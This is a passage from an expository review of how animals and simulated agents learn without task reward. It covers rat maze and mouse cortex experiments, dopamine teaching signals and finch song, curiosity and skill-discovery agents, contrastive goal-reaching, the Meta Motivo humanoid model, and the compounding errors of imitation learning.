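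For example, suppose running at 20 centimetres a second always produces flow at the same speed. A mouse can learn to predict a flow of 20 when it runs at that speed, so if the flow suddenly stops, the error is −20. If the flow is instead unrelated to running and averages 10, the best prediction is always 10, and a sudden stop in the flow gives an error of −10 whether the mouse is running or sitting still.

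Seeing alone changes the visual cortex. *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons' responses change after a dark-reared mouse's first visual experience, and again after its first experience of vision coupled to movement. The second change seems to depend on learning within the visual cortex. In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, researchers inhibited a plasticity-related enzyme in one hemisphere of six mice during their first six sessions of coupled vision. Mismatch responses were weaker in that hemisphere than in the other, although both had the same experience.

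The locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that sends the chemical noradrenaline across the cortex, can speed up this learning. According to *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, stimulating its fibres for minutes reproduced changes that normally take days. If the signal carries prediction errors, it can help a mouse learn what running does without making fast flow better than slow flow.

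### Rats that knew the maze before it held food

The classic evidence that animals learn about their surroundings without reward comes from maze experiments. Hugh Blodgett (1929) ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end. Another found none for the first six days and ate later in their home cages. These rats kept making many wrong turns until Blodgett put food in the maze on the seventh day. Their errors then fell sharply, almost to the level of the rats that had always found food.

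Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran rats through a maze with 14 choice points and gave them no food there until the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food from the start. Tolman took this as evidence of latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

The speed of the change matters because the one-step value rule described earlier would produce it only slowly. If every value starts at zero, the first meal raises only the value of the last choice point. The second meal can raise the value of the one before it, and so on, so the effect takes 14 rewarded runs to reach the start of the maze. A rule that credited every turn of a successful run at once would be faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns. A rat that already knows the layout needs only one meal to learn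 where the food is, and can then work out the route.

One objection is that the rats may have had an incentive even without food in the maze. An experimenter took each rat out at the end of a run, and it ate some time later. Getting out may have been rewarding in itself, and so may exploring. The rats that found no food in the maze made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by, so something seems to have favoured the shorter route.

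Weak incentives could explain the whole result if they were enough for the rats to learn the route but gave them little reason to take it quickly. The experiments therefore don't prove that rats can learn a maze without any incentive, but they do show that the rats knew much more than their behaviour revealed. The rats were also already hungry, so they only had to learn where the food was, not to like it.

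### Ten days in a corridor without water

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) reports a modern version of this experiment that also recorded changes in the brain. Mice ran on a ball through two virtual corridors whose walls showed pieces of photographs, such as leaves or circles. Mice in the task group were thirsty and could get water in one of the corridors. Mice in the exposure group ran through the same corridors for similar periods, but they were not thirsty and got no water there.

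The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. For each neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished the corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron that averages 3 in the leaf corridor and 2 in the circle corridor, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3.

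After training, both the task group and the exposure group had many more selective neurons in the medial visual areas, towards the middle of the brain. Mice that had seen only striped patterns did not. When the researchers introduced a second leaf corridor that never held water, neural responses to the two leaf corridors also became more distinct in both groups, even though the exposure group had never received water in either corridor.

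The one remaining difference was in a group of neurons in the anterior visual areas. In the task mice only, these neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and went quiet when the water arrived. Their activity was higher when a mouse licked in expectation of water that never came, and it faded in the second leaf corridor once the mice had learned that this corridor never had water. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward.

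The main comparison involved only four task mice and nine exposure mice, so it could have missed moderate differences between the groups. But it is strong evidence that much of the change in visual cortex during training does not require a reward. In earlier studies without an exposure group, some changes attributed to the task may have come from just seeing the pictures.

To test whether the changes were useful, the researchers trained 23 new mice to find water in one of two corridors:

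| Ten days before training | Mice | Told the corridors apart on the first day of active training | After five days of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran past the same pictures, no water | 11 | Generally yes | High performance |
| Ran past striped patterns, no water | 7 | No | High performance |
| No virtual corridors | 5 | No | High performance |

The mice that had seen only stripes had spent just as long running in virtual reality, so the benefit came from the pictures. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* found a similar effect with sounds. Mice learned to categorize the sounds faster if they had also heard them without a task, whether before training or between training sessions.

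Exposure couldn't teach the mice which corridor would later contain water, because nothing in those ten days indicated which one it would be. At the start of active training, one of the pretrained mice licked in both corridors, then stopped licking in the dry one after about ten trials. It could probably already tell the pictures apart, but it needed water to learn which corridor to lick in.

The mice also had some control over what they saw. The corridor moved at a fixed 60 centimetres a second when a mouse ran faster than 6 centimetres a second, and otherwise stood still. The mice could therefore learn that running moved the scene, although running faster didn't speed it up and they couldn't choose which corridor came next.

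### Dopamine when nobody gives a reward

An animal's brain can also respond to events as if they were rewards when no experimenter has given it any. Dopamine, which brains use to learn from reward, is best known for tracking reward prediction error.

*Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023) measured dopamine in 14 mice that were free to explore an empty arena in the dark. There was no task, signal or food. Software split the mice's behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as turning, pausing or rearing onto the hind legs, which typically lasted 0.4 seconds.

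Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps assemble movements, rose briefly during nearly every syllable. The rises were about as large as when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. When a syllable came with a larger rise than usual, the mouse used it more often over the next few minutes.

That correlation doesn't show that dopamine caused the change, so the researchers triggered dopamine release themselves. Whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable, a pulse of light made its dopamine fibres release roughly a natural amount. The mice began to perform that syllable more often, and the effect lasted into later sessions without the light. If the light came only after the fastest versions of a syllable, the mice later performed it faster, and if it came only after the slowest, they slowed down. But only some of the mice learned, and these tended to be the ones whose behaviour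 had followed their own dopamine most closely.

The mice changed their behaviour without being given a reward, but their brains were producing a signal that could reinforce one movement over another. Without these measurements, an observer might have concluded that the mice needed no feedback on their actions. An animal that gets no reward from the experimenter may still be evaluating what it does.

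It is still unclear whether the mice were evaluating anything. A simple reinforcement learning model that treated dopamine as the reward produced syllable sequences much like those of real mice. But Markowitz and colleagues offer four possible sources for the dopamine signal. It might be a command from the motor system to use some movements more, a comparison between the chosen movement and the expected one, or an error in predicting what the mouse would sense. It might also be random fluctuation that the brain treats as reward, although they think the consistent change in behaviour over a session is evidence against this.

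Dopamine responds to some prediction errors that don't involve value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats during sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue predicts another, and only later that one of them predicts a reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. A dopamine response during latent learning therefore suggests that the brain has a teaching signal, but not necessarily that it judges an outcome to be good.

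### A signal that reinforces repetition

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal that reinforces actions regardless of their results. The mice in the study were still rewarded with water. They heard a burst of tones and had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low.

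In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. The rise shrank as the mouse learned which way it would go after each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, but hardly changed when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. This pattern fits an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an action is in a given situation rather than how good its result is.

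Artificially releasing dopamine there as a mouse made its choice gradually biased the mouse towards repeating that choice after the same kind of sound, but did not make it prefer the place where it received the stimulation. Mice without dopamine in this region learned the task more slowly and less well.

A simplified version of the rule shows why repetition alone can't teach the task. Let *h* be the strength of the habit of going left after a high tone, from 0 to 1. After each left turn, *h* moves a fraction α of the way towards 1, and after each right turn it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the mouse turns left with probability *p*, the average change is:

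α[p(1 − h) − (1 − p)h] = α(p − h)

If habit alone controls the mouse, *p* equals *h* and the average change is zero. Chance can still shift the habit, but a habit that starts at 0.5 is as likely to settle on the wrong port as the right one.

Now suppose that the mouse has already learned from water rewards to turn left 80% of the time, while *h* is still 0.5. With α = 0.1, the habit grows at first by 0.03 per trial on average, so it comes to match what the mouse learned from reward. It would grow just as fast if turning left were a mistake.

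The researchers' own model behaved similarly. It couldn't learn the task from action prediction error alone, but it could from reward prediction error alone, and it learned faster with both. In mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum didn't consistently affect choices until the animals were right more than about 65% of the time, when they had a mostly correct pattern to repeat.

Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the dopamine Markowitz and colleagues measured may also reflect action prediction errors. If so, the mice in the empty arena were settling into patterns of movement rather than pursuing anything their brains rated as good. An internal teaching signal therefore does not prove that an animal is evaluating outcomes internally, although learning without an external reward can involve such evaluation.

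### How a finch judges its own song

Young male zebra finches provide better evidence of internal evaluation, because they practise towards a standard. They memorise an adult tutor's song, typically by 35 days of age, and practise over the following weeks until their own song resembles it, even if the tutor isn't there to correct them.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, raised six male birds with their parents until about 47 days old, then isolated them. From day 61 to day 100, they recorded the birds' song and the dopamine in a song-related brain region, and tracked 25 syllables (here meaning sounds). For each attempt at a syllable, they calculated how far the sound was from the bird's eventual adult version and compared this with the average of the previous 11 attempts.

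If those 11 attempts were on average 10 units from the adult version, a new attempt 8 units away is better than usual. A few weeks later, when the average distance has fallen to 6, the same sound would be worse than usual. About a quarter of a second after the sound began, dopamine rose for better-than-usual attempts in 24 of the 25 syllables and fell for worse-than-usual ones in all 25. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to change in the direction associated with higher dopamine.

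These numbers come from the original paper. An *Author correction* later reported that a file conversion had clipped the loudest parts of the signal, affecting 15.9% of the audio data. The researchers redid the analyses and figures with the original audio and changed some of the text. They say the conclusions still hold.

Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against the song each bird ended up with, not directly against the tutor's song, which leaves room for another explanation. If dopamine steers the song, the bird will end up singing whatever came with high dopamine, even if the dopamine was initially random. Attempts close to the final song would then have higher dopamine without the bird comparing them with a memory of the tutor's song.

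Earlier work makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. When researchers distorted what adult finches heard as they sang, dopamine fell after the distorted syllables and rose after undistorted ones. The experimenters chose which syllables to distort, so the dopamine must have depended on what the bird heard. Young finches also end up singing something close to their tutor's song, which random steering would not achieve.

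Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to control dopamine during development to show that it causes the learning. In a preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that inhibiting dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences caused adult birds' learned songs to deteriorate gradually. This shows that the signal helps to maintain a song, but not that young birds use it in the same way to learn one.

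A finch practising alone gets no reward from outside, but its own brain appears to provide outcome feedback after every attempt. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, such a learner needs an internal reward function that represents good performance. The young finch has learned from a tutor which song to aim for, but its tendency to treat a match with that song as success is more plausibly innate.

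### What evolution has already supplied

Evolution is a confound in all of these experiments because the animals already have evolved drives and tendencies. The rat in the maze gets hungry, the kitten at the cliff tends to avoid falling, and the finch has a drive to practise. In *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, finches that were prevented from singing for a while sang sooner and more intensely afterwards. The effect was stronger after longer interruptions and depended on dopamine.

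Part of the method for learning from results also seems to be built in. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. An animal with such a circuit can use many different events as feedback if something in its brain connects them to dopamine. The events connected to dopamine at birth are a large part of what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes means by innate drives.

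Cortical cultures have neurons that can change their connections, but they have no midbrain dopamine system, no hunger and no tutor's song to imitate. The fact that an animal learns without reward is therefore poor evidence that a culture could learn a task from the same kind of input. Nor does a culture's failure to learn without feedback show that an animal needs feedback from an experimenter, because the animal may produce its own.

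The evidence that animals can learn without evaluation is strongest for learning about the world. Unrewarded mice learned to distinguish pictures that had no consequences for them, and their visual cortex showed no sign of the reward prediction found in mice that were trained on the task. But Zhong and colleagues did not record from dopamine neurons, and Costa and colleagues found that dopamine can also respond to neutral cues. A direct test would block dopamine during the ten days of exposure and restore it before training with water. If those mice still learned faster than mice that had never seen the pictures, learning to tell the pictures apart would not depend on dopamine, the brain's best-known teaching signal.

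## Simulated agents trained without a task reward

A simulated agent has only the signals that its program and environment supply, so researchers can list everything it learns from. Animals are harder to study this way, because an experimenter can withhold food but can't easily switch off the teaching signals inside the brain. Simulated agents have learned to play video games, walk and pick up objects without any task reward. Some receive an intrinsic reward for surprising events, or for behaving in ways that are easy to tell apart. Others learn which actions lead to which states, and use that knowledge to reach a goal.

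### Curiosity

A curious agent, in the technical sense, is one whose intrinsic reward is the error of its own predictor. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as:

r = −ln p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is what the agent senses now, a is its action, x′ is what it senses next, and φ(x′) is a compressed description of x′. The reward is the same quantity as surprise in the free energy principle, but the curious agent tries to increase it. If the paddle moves somewhere new and the predictor had given the result a probability of 0.1, the reward is 2.30. Once the predictor has learned to give that result a probability of 0.9, the reward is only 0.11, and the agent gets more reward by trying something else.

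The method comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Burda and colleagues ran it on 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to measure the results. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The agents did better when they predicted features that helped a network infer which action the agent had just taken, since these tend to capture what the agent controls. With those features, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent practising on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

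An agent that seeks surprise can score points because games tend to make success more surprising than failure. Burda and colleagues had already removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, which can reveal a lot about how well the agent is playing. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. But dying still sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so a low reward followed death even though nothing marked death as bad. The restart is therefore outcome feedback supplied by the game's designers. Designers also tend to put new scenery and harder challenges after each success, so that novelty and progress go together. In a few games novelty and progress don't go together, and there the curious agent could do worse than a random one.

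Curious agents also learned Pong. When they controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator. Against the game's built-in opponent, rallies kept getting longer after the agents' scores had levelled off, so the agents were maximising bounces rather than points.

DishBrain's rallies also got longer, which Kagan and colleagues explained by saying that neurons avoid surprise. An agent that seeks surprise can learn the same behaviour in an ordinary video game, where a miss leads to a familiar restart. In DishBrain, a miss led to random stimulation, so a curious agent playing under those rules would have had a reason to miss.

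### The noisy television

The preference for surprise is a problem when some events are random. If a button switches a television to one of 100 equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 0.01. Every press therefore earns the agent a reward of 4.6, however often it has pressed the button, while a corridor it knows perfectly earns it nothing.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into a maze of nine rooms, with a task reward of 1 at the far end. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action to change the channel, these agents learned drastically more slowly, though some still learned to reach the goal if the run was long enough.

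*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measures the distraction in two agents. One used random network distillation (RND), a later curiosity method that rewards observations unlike those the agent has seen before. The other had no curiosity reward and simply tried to reach a goal. With a television in one room, the RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as the other agent did. It visited 91% of the environment's 371 states, many of which existed only because of the television, while the other agent visited 36%. But the RND agent's success rate fell by about 11%, not much more than the other agent's drop of about 8%.

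One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictor instead of its error. The predictor's error on the television doesn't fall with experience, so watching it earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes this approach, distinguishing uncertainty that more experience can reduce from randomness that it can't. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed curiosity rewards based on error and on improvement in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a new improvement-based reward against his in a grid where half the cells show random images.

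### Skills that a program can tell apart

Curiosity trains one policy that keeps moving on to new things. Skill discovery instead produces a set of behaviours the agent can repeat. In Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), *Diversity is All You Need*, or DIAYN, the program picks a skill number z at random at the start of each episode, and the policy acts on both z and the current state. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states and guesses z. The method maximises:

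I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S) = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is entropy. The right-hand side is easier to read. Its three terms favour using all the skills, making the skill easy to guess from the state, and acting as randomly as possible within each skill. The first term is fixed because the program picks skills evenly, and a standard algorithm takes care of the third. For the second, the agent receives this reward at each step:

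r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place.

Suppose the agent controls a paddle and has two skills, so p(z) is 0.5. At first, both skills move the paddle at random. By chance, skill 1 spends 60% of its time in the upper half of the screen and skill 2 spends 60% in the lower half. A discriminator that has learned this gives skill 1 a probability of 0.6 whenever the paddle is in the upper half. Skill 1 now receives a reward of ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 per step in the upper half and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 in the lower half, so it learns to stay in the upper half. The skills then become easier to tell apart, which increases the rewards further. In the end, each skill stays in its own half and receives ln 2, or 0.69, on every step, which is the maximum for two skills.

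The ball played no part in this, and neither skill learned to hit it. But if the discriminator receives only whether the paddle hit or missed the ball, it can distinguish the skills only by that result, so one skill should learn to hit the ball and the other to miss it. The programmer's choice of features adds information about outcomes to the training, even though neither outcome counts as better.

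Eysenbach and colleagues describe choosing what information the discriminator gets as a way to add prior knowledge. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to visit five points in order. It did better when the discriminator had been given only the ant's centre of mass during skill learning, since the skills then had to move the whole body around.

The constant −ln p(z) in the reward affects whether the agent tries to prolong an episode. Without it, the reward is never positive, so the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. Including the constant makes the reward normally zero or more, which gives the agent a reason to keep going. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a designer can leave the constant out when finishing quickly is desirable, as in driving a car up a hill. In an environment where falling over ends the episode, the constant would reward staying upright.

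DIAYN produced skills for running, hopping and doing flips, and in some standard tasks one of the skills solved the task. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. The method does not require the skills to be very different. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) points out that when a body has many joints, the discriminator can distinguish skills by a few of those joints, so a slightly different bend of the knee could be enough.

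*METRA* (2023) deals with this by rewarding distance. It learns a map φ in which one step in the environment can cover a distance of at most 1, and gives each skill a direction z in that map. The reward for moving from s to s′ is:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The rewards along a path add up to the total distance covered in the skill's direction. In a corridor, a skill that walks ten steps to the right can get a total reward of 10, while one that stops after a single step gets at most 1. DIAYN's discriminator could identify both skills with equal confidence. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses rewards of this form and finds that the randomness DIAYN encourages can be harmful with them, because a policy that acts completely at random no longer depends on its skill.

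### How much task reward do the skills still need?

Someone has to find out which of the learned skills suits a task. Eysenbach and colleagues measured the task reward each skill earned, then trained the best one further on that reward. It learned faster than a policy that started from random weights, for all three bodies they tested. But they left the steps spent learning skills out of the comparison, on the assumption that practice is plentiful and only the reward is hard to get. That's fair if a person has to judge every attempt. If simulation time is the main limit, the comparison doesn't show that learning skills first saves any.

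*Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* measures the head start differently, by how long an agent trained on the task reward takes to match skills learned without it. This took about 340,000 steps for a two-legged "cheetah", 1.2 million for the ant and 55 million for a humanoid. The figures are rough (the humanoid's has a margin of 27 million either way), but the head start was largest for the most difficult body.

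The Unsupervised RL Benchmark was an early attempt to compare methods on equal terms. Agents first practise without a task reward, then adapt to twelve control tasks that provide one. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) found that eight leading methods made progress but none solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) recommended practising with a world model and keeping it for the task. The pretrained policy was worth keeping only in some cases, and the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, had to be trained from scratch on the task reward. This matches the theory that a world model is useful for any goal but doesn't determine which goal to pursue.

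### Learning which actions lead where

Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no intrinsic reward for exploring. The agent remembers its episodes and learns which states tend to follow which actions. At each training step, the program takes a state s and an action a from memory, together with a state that came later in the same episode and several states from other episodes. It adjusts the networks so that the state that really followed gets the highest score. After enough training, the score of a possible goal g approaches:

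score(s, a, g) = ln Q(s, a, g) − ln ρ(g)

Q is how likely the agent is to be at the goal g later if it takes action a now, with later times counting for less, and ρ(g) is how common g is among future states overall. Suppose g makes up 10% of all future states, 30% of those that follow "up", and 5% of those that follow "down". "Up" scores ln(30/10) = 1.10 and "down" scores ln(5/10) = −0.69, so an agent with this goal learns to go up.

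The agent doesn't need to be told whether it reached the goal. When the states are discrete, trying to be at the goal as much as possible is mathematically the same as maximising a reward of 1 for each step spent there, so in a sense the agent is still maximising reward. In practice, though, it can learn even from an episode that ends far from the goal, because the episode contains thousands of examples of which states followed which. An ordinary agent would get a reward of zero at every step of that episode.

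Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one observation of the finished task, such as a lid resting on a box, and had it try for that goal in every episode. Three of the tasks involved a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. They are hopeless for an agent that acts at random. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 of the maze. The contrastive agent had its first success after this many episodes, on average:

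| Task | Episodes before the first success |
| --- | --- |
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Find the way through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Before its first success, the agent had learned to move the arm, then push the object, and then pick it up. It did better with the single hard goal than with a range of easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen.

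It also did much better than agents that received rewards. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, rarely reached the goal even with a detailed reward that the task's designers had written to guide it. Liu and colleagues checked that SAC was working by plotting its reward, which rose throughout training even though SAC wasn't completing the task. Other work has solved these tasks with rewards, but this result shows that learning to reach a goal can be easier than learning from a reward meant to lead there.

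Liu and colleagues don't know why the agent explores so well. Training the policy on the one goal alone made it worse, so the networks' specialising in that goal can't be the explanation. The form of the scoring network matters, since a version that processed the state, action and goal together, instead of comparing two separate representations, was much less effective. When the researchers gave an agent in a maze a goal it could not reach, it apparently headed for the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. This kind of exploration therefore depends on someone choosing a sensible goal.

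### A thousand layers

The single-goal study used small networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with much deeper ones, on a range of goals. They measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal, which is not the same as a success rate:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
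| Arm pushes an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid in the open | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows an improvement of about a thousandfold, but the humanoid still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. In the open, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a smaller maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall.

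On eight of the ten tasks, the deeper contrastive agents beat every other method, including SAC and other algorithms that received a reward of 1 for being near the goal. They did not surpass SAC on the other two tasks, both humanoid mazes. Adding layers did not help the reward-trained algorithms. These results are stronger evidence that self-supervision can compete with reward than those of the single-goal study, because they cover more tasks and bodies. But the reward-trained algorithms received only a simple reward, and they might have done better with a carefully designed one. On the open-ground humanoid task, the deep agent also needed 6.4 hours to match what SAC had reached in half an hour.

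The result depended on the experience collected as well as the size of the network. In one experiment, an agent explored while two other networks, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its records. When the explorer was a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the explorer was shallow, it explored less of the environment, and both learners did badly. So a network can learn to reach goals from another agent's experience if that agent visited enough places. In separate tests with fixed datasets, extra depth brought little benefit, and performance dropped sharply in two of three environments.

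The newest work extends these methods. According to their titles, *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) applies contrastive learning to handling objects, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) has agents practise on goals they set themselves. The designer would then not have to set the goals, but would still have to write the rule for choosing them.

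### Humanoids that take requests

A behavioural foundation model is a policy that can carry out many different requests without further training. Meta Motivo, from Meta's research laboratory, is a behavioural foundation model that controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) compared it with agents that were each trained on reward for a single request.

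The model learns where each of its policies leads before any reward is specified. For a given state and action, it estimates how often the agent will visit every other state in future, giving later visits less weight. Once a reward is specified, the action's value is calculated by multiplying each state's estimated visits by its reward and adding the results. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the discounted future steps add up to 10. If the paddle goes up now, it will be level with the ball for 3 of those steps, and if it goes down, for 1. With a reward of 1 for being level, "up" has a value of 3 and "down" has a value of 1. If the reward is −1 instead, the same estimates give values of −3 and −1, so "down" is better.

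It takes 358 numbers to describe the body's state, so there are too many possible states to list. The model therefore uses forward-backward representations, two networks whose outputs are multiplied to give approximate visit counts. The model represents each request as a short list of numbers, z, and has a policy for every z. To turn a reward function into z, the program takes a sample of states, multiplies the backward network's output for each state by that state's reward, and averages the results. For a target pose, z is the backward network's output for that pose.

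In complex bodies, this method alone tends to learn only a few unhelpful policies. To train Meta Motivo, Tirinzoni and colleagues added 29 hours of recorded human movement, in 8,902 clips. A discriminator learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones. The agent received no task reward, but it received a higher reward for movements that the discriminator classified as human. The recordings contained body positions but no actions, so the agent had to learn to produce such movements through 30 million steps of practice.

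| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Best agent trained for that request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on 45 reward functions | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Reached one of 50 chosen poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Followed a new recorded motion | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Meta Motivo because its figures are averages over five training runs, while those for the agents trained on individual rewards and poses come from the best of five. More importantly, the missing reward doesn't explain the whole gap in reaching poses. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained one agent to reach any pose, with a reward for getting there, it succeeded only 44% of the time. A single policy that has to handle every request seems to lose a lot of accuracy with or without a reward.

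Meta Motivo also did better with human judges than in the scores. The judges found that it carried out the reward-based requests about as often as the specialists did, and they thought its movements looked more human in 83% of cases. The reward functions left many details of the movements unspecified, so the specialists had found ways to score highly that people would not have chosen. Meta Motivo learned some of these details from the recordings, but it had trouble with movements that were rare in them, such as those on the ground. It also couldn't sense or handle objects.

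By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to robots. *OMG* (2026) groups Meta Motivo with BFM-Zero, another forward-backward model, as systems that choose a behaviour on request without further training.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn as well from recorded data as from acting. They gave a forward-backward agent all 30 million steps that Meta Motivo's training method had collected, and trained it for just as long without letting it act. It did substantially worse than Meta Motivo. But it also lacked the reward for moving like a person, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from being unable to act.

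Together with the contrastive results, this makes a good case that agents can become competent without a task reward. However, the data in all these experiments came from a closed loop, in which some agent acted and recorded what followed, so the results are not evidence that passive input would be enough. People also supplied a good deal of direction, through the goal in the single-goal study, the features in DIAYN, the restarts in Atari games and the human movements in Meta Motivo.

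## Robots and language agents: recorded data against experience of outcomes

Most robots and language agents start by copying recordings of someone else doing the task, such as a person steering a robot arm to handle a pile of laundry or buying things on a practice website. Some agents then practise the task themselves. While practising, they see what their own actions lead to, and they may also learn whether they succeeded. When an experiment adds both kinds of information together, it is hard to tell which one helped.

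### How small errors add up

Even flawless recordings cover only the situations that the expert gets into. When a learner trained by imitation makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation the expert never faced. It then has nothing to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculate how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If the learner has the same error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

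With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the limit for plain imitation, T²ε, is 100 mistakes. This is no useful guarantee, because the learner could be wrong at every step. With u = 1, the other limit is one mistake.

Many tasks fall somewhere in between. Suppose the right moves alternate between left and right, and the learner has learned to do the opposite of its last move. If it slips and repeats a move, all its later moves are wrong until it slips again. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes that fits this case:

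T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / 4ε + 1/2

At a 1% error rate, this gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. It gives 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 1.9 in 20, so doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples the mistakes.

The better guarantee holds only if the expert could recover from the mistakes. If a robot drops a cup and breaks it, no later action helps, and u can be as large as T.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method that gives the learner practice in the situations its own actions lead to. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a kart trained by plain imitation kept falling off. More laps by the expert did not help, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling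 off after 15 rounds of one lap each. DAgger also fixed a problem in Super Mario Bros., where the imitator had not learned what to do when standing right against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one.

The benefit was smaller in a reading task, where a program identified handwritten words letter by letter and used each guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%, because little of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses. Errors compound most when the learner's actions largely determine what it senses next, as they do for a robot.

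DAgger uses no reward, but the learner has to act and an expert has to judge every situation. Because the learner copies the expert's answers, it also has no way to become better than the expert.

### Copying the wrong cause

A second problem with imitation can arise even when the learner predicts the expert almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking well in the recordings but fails on the road, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

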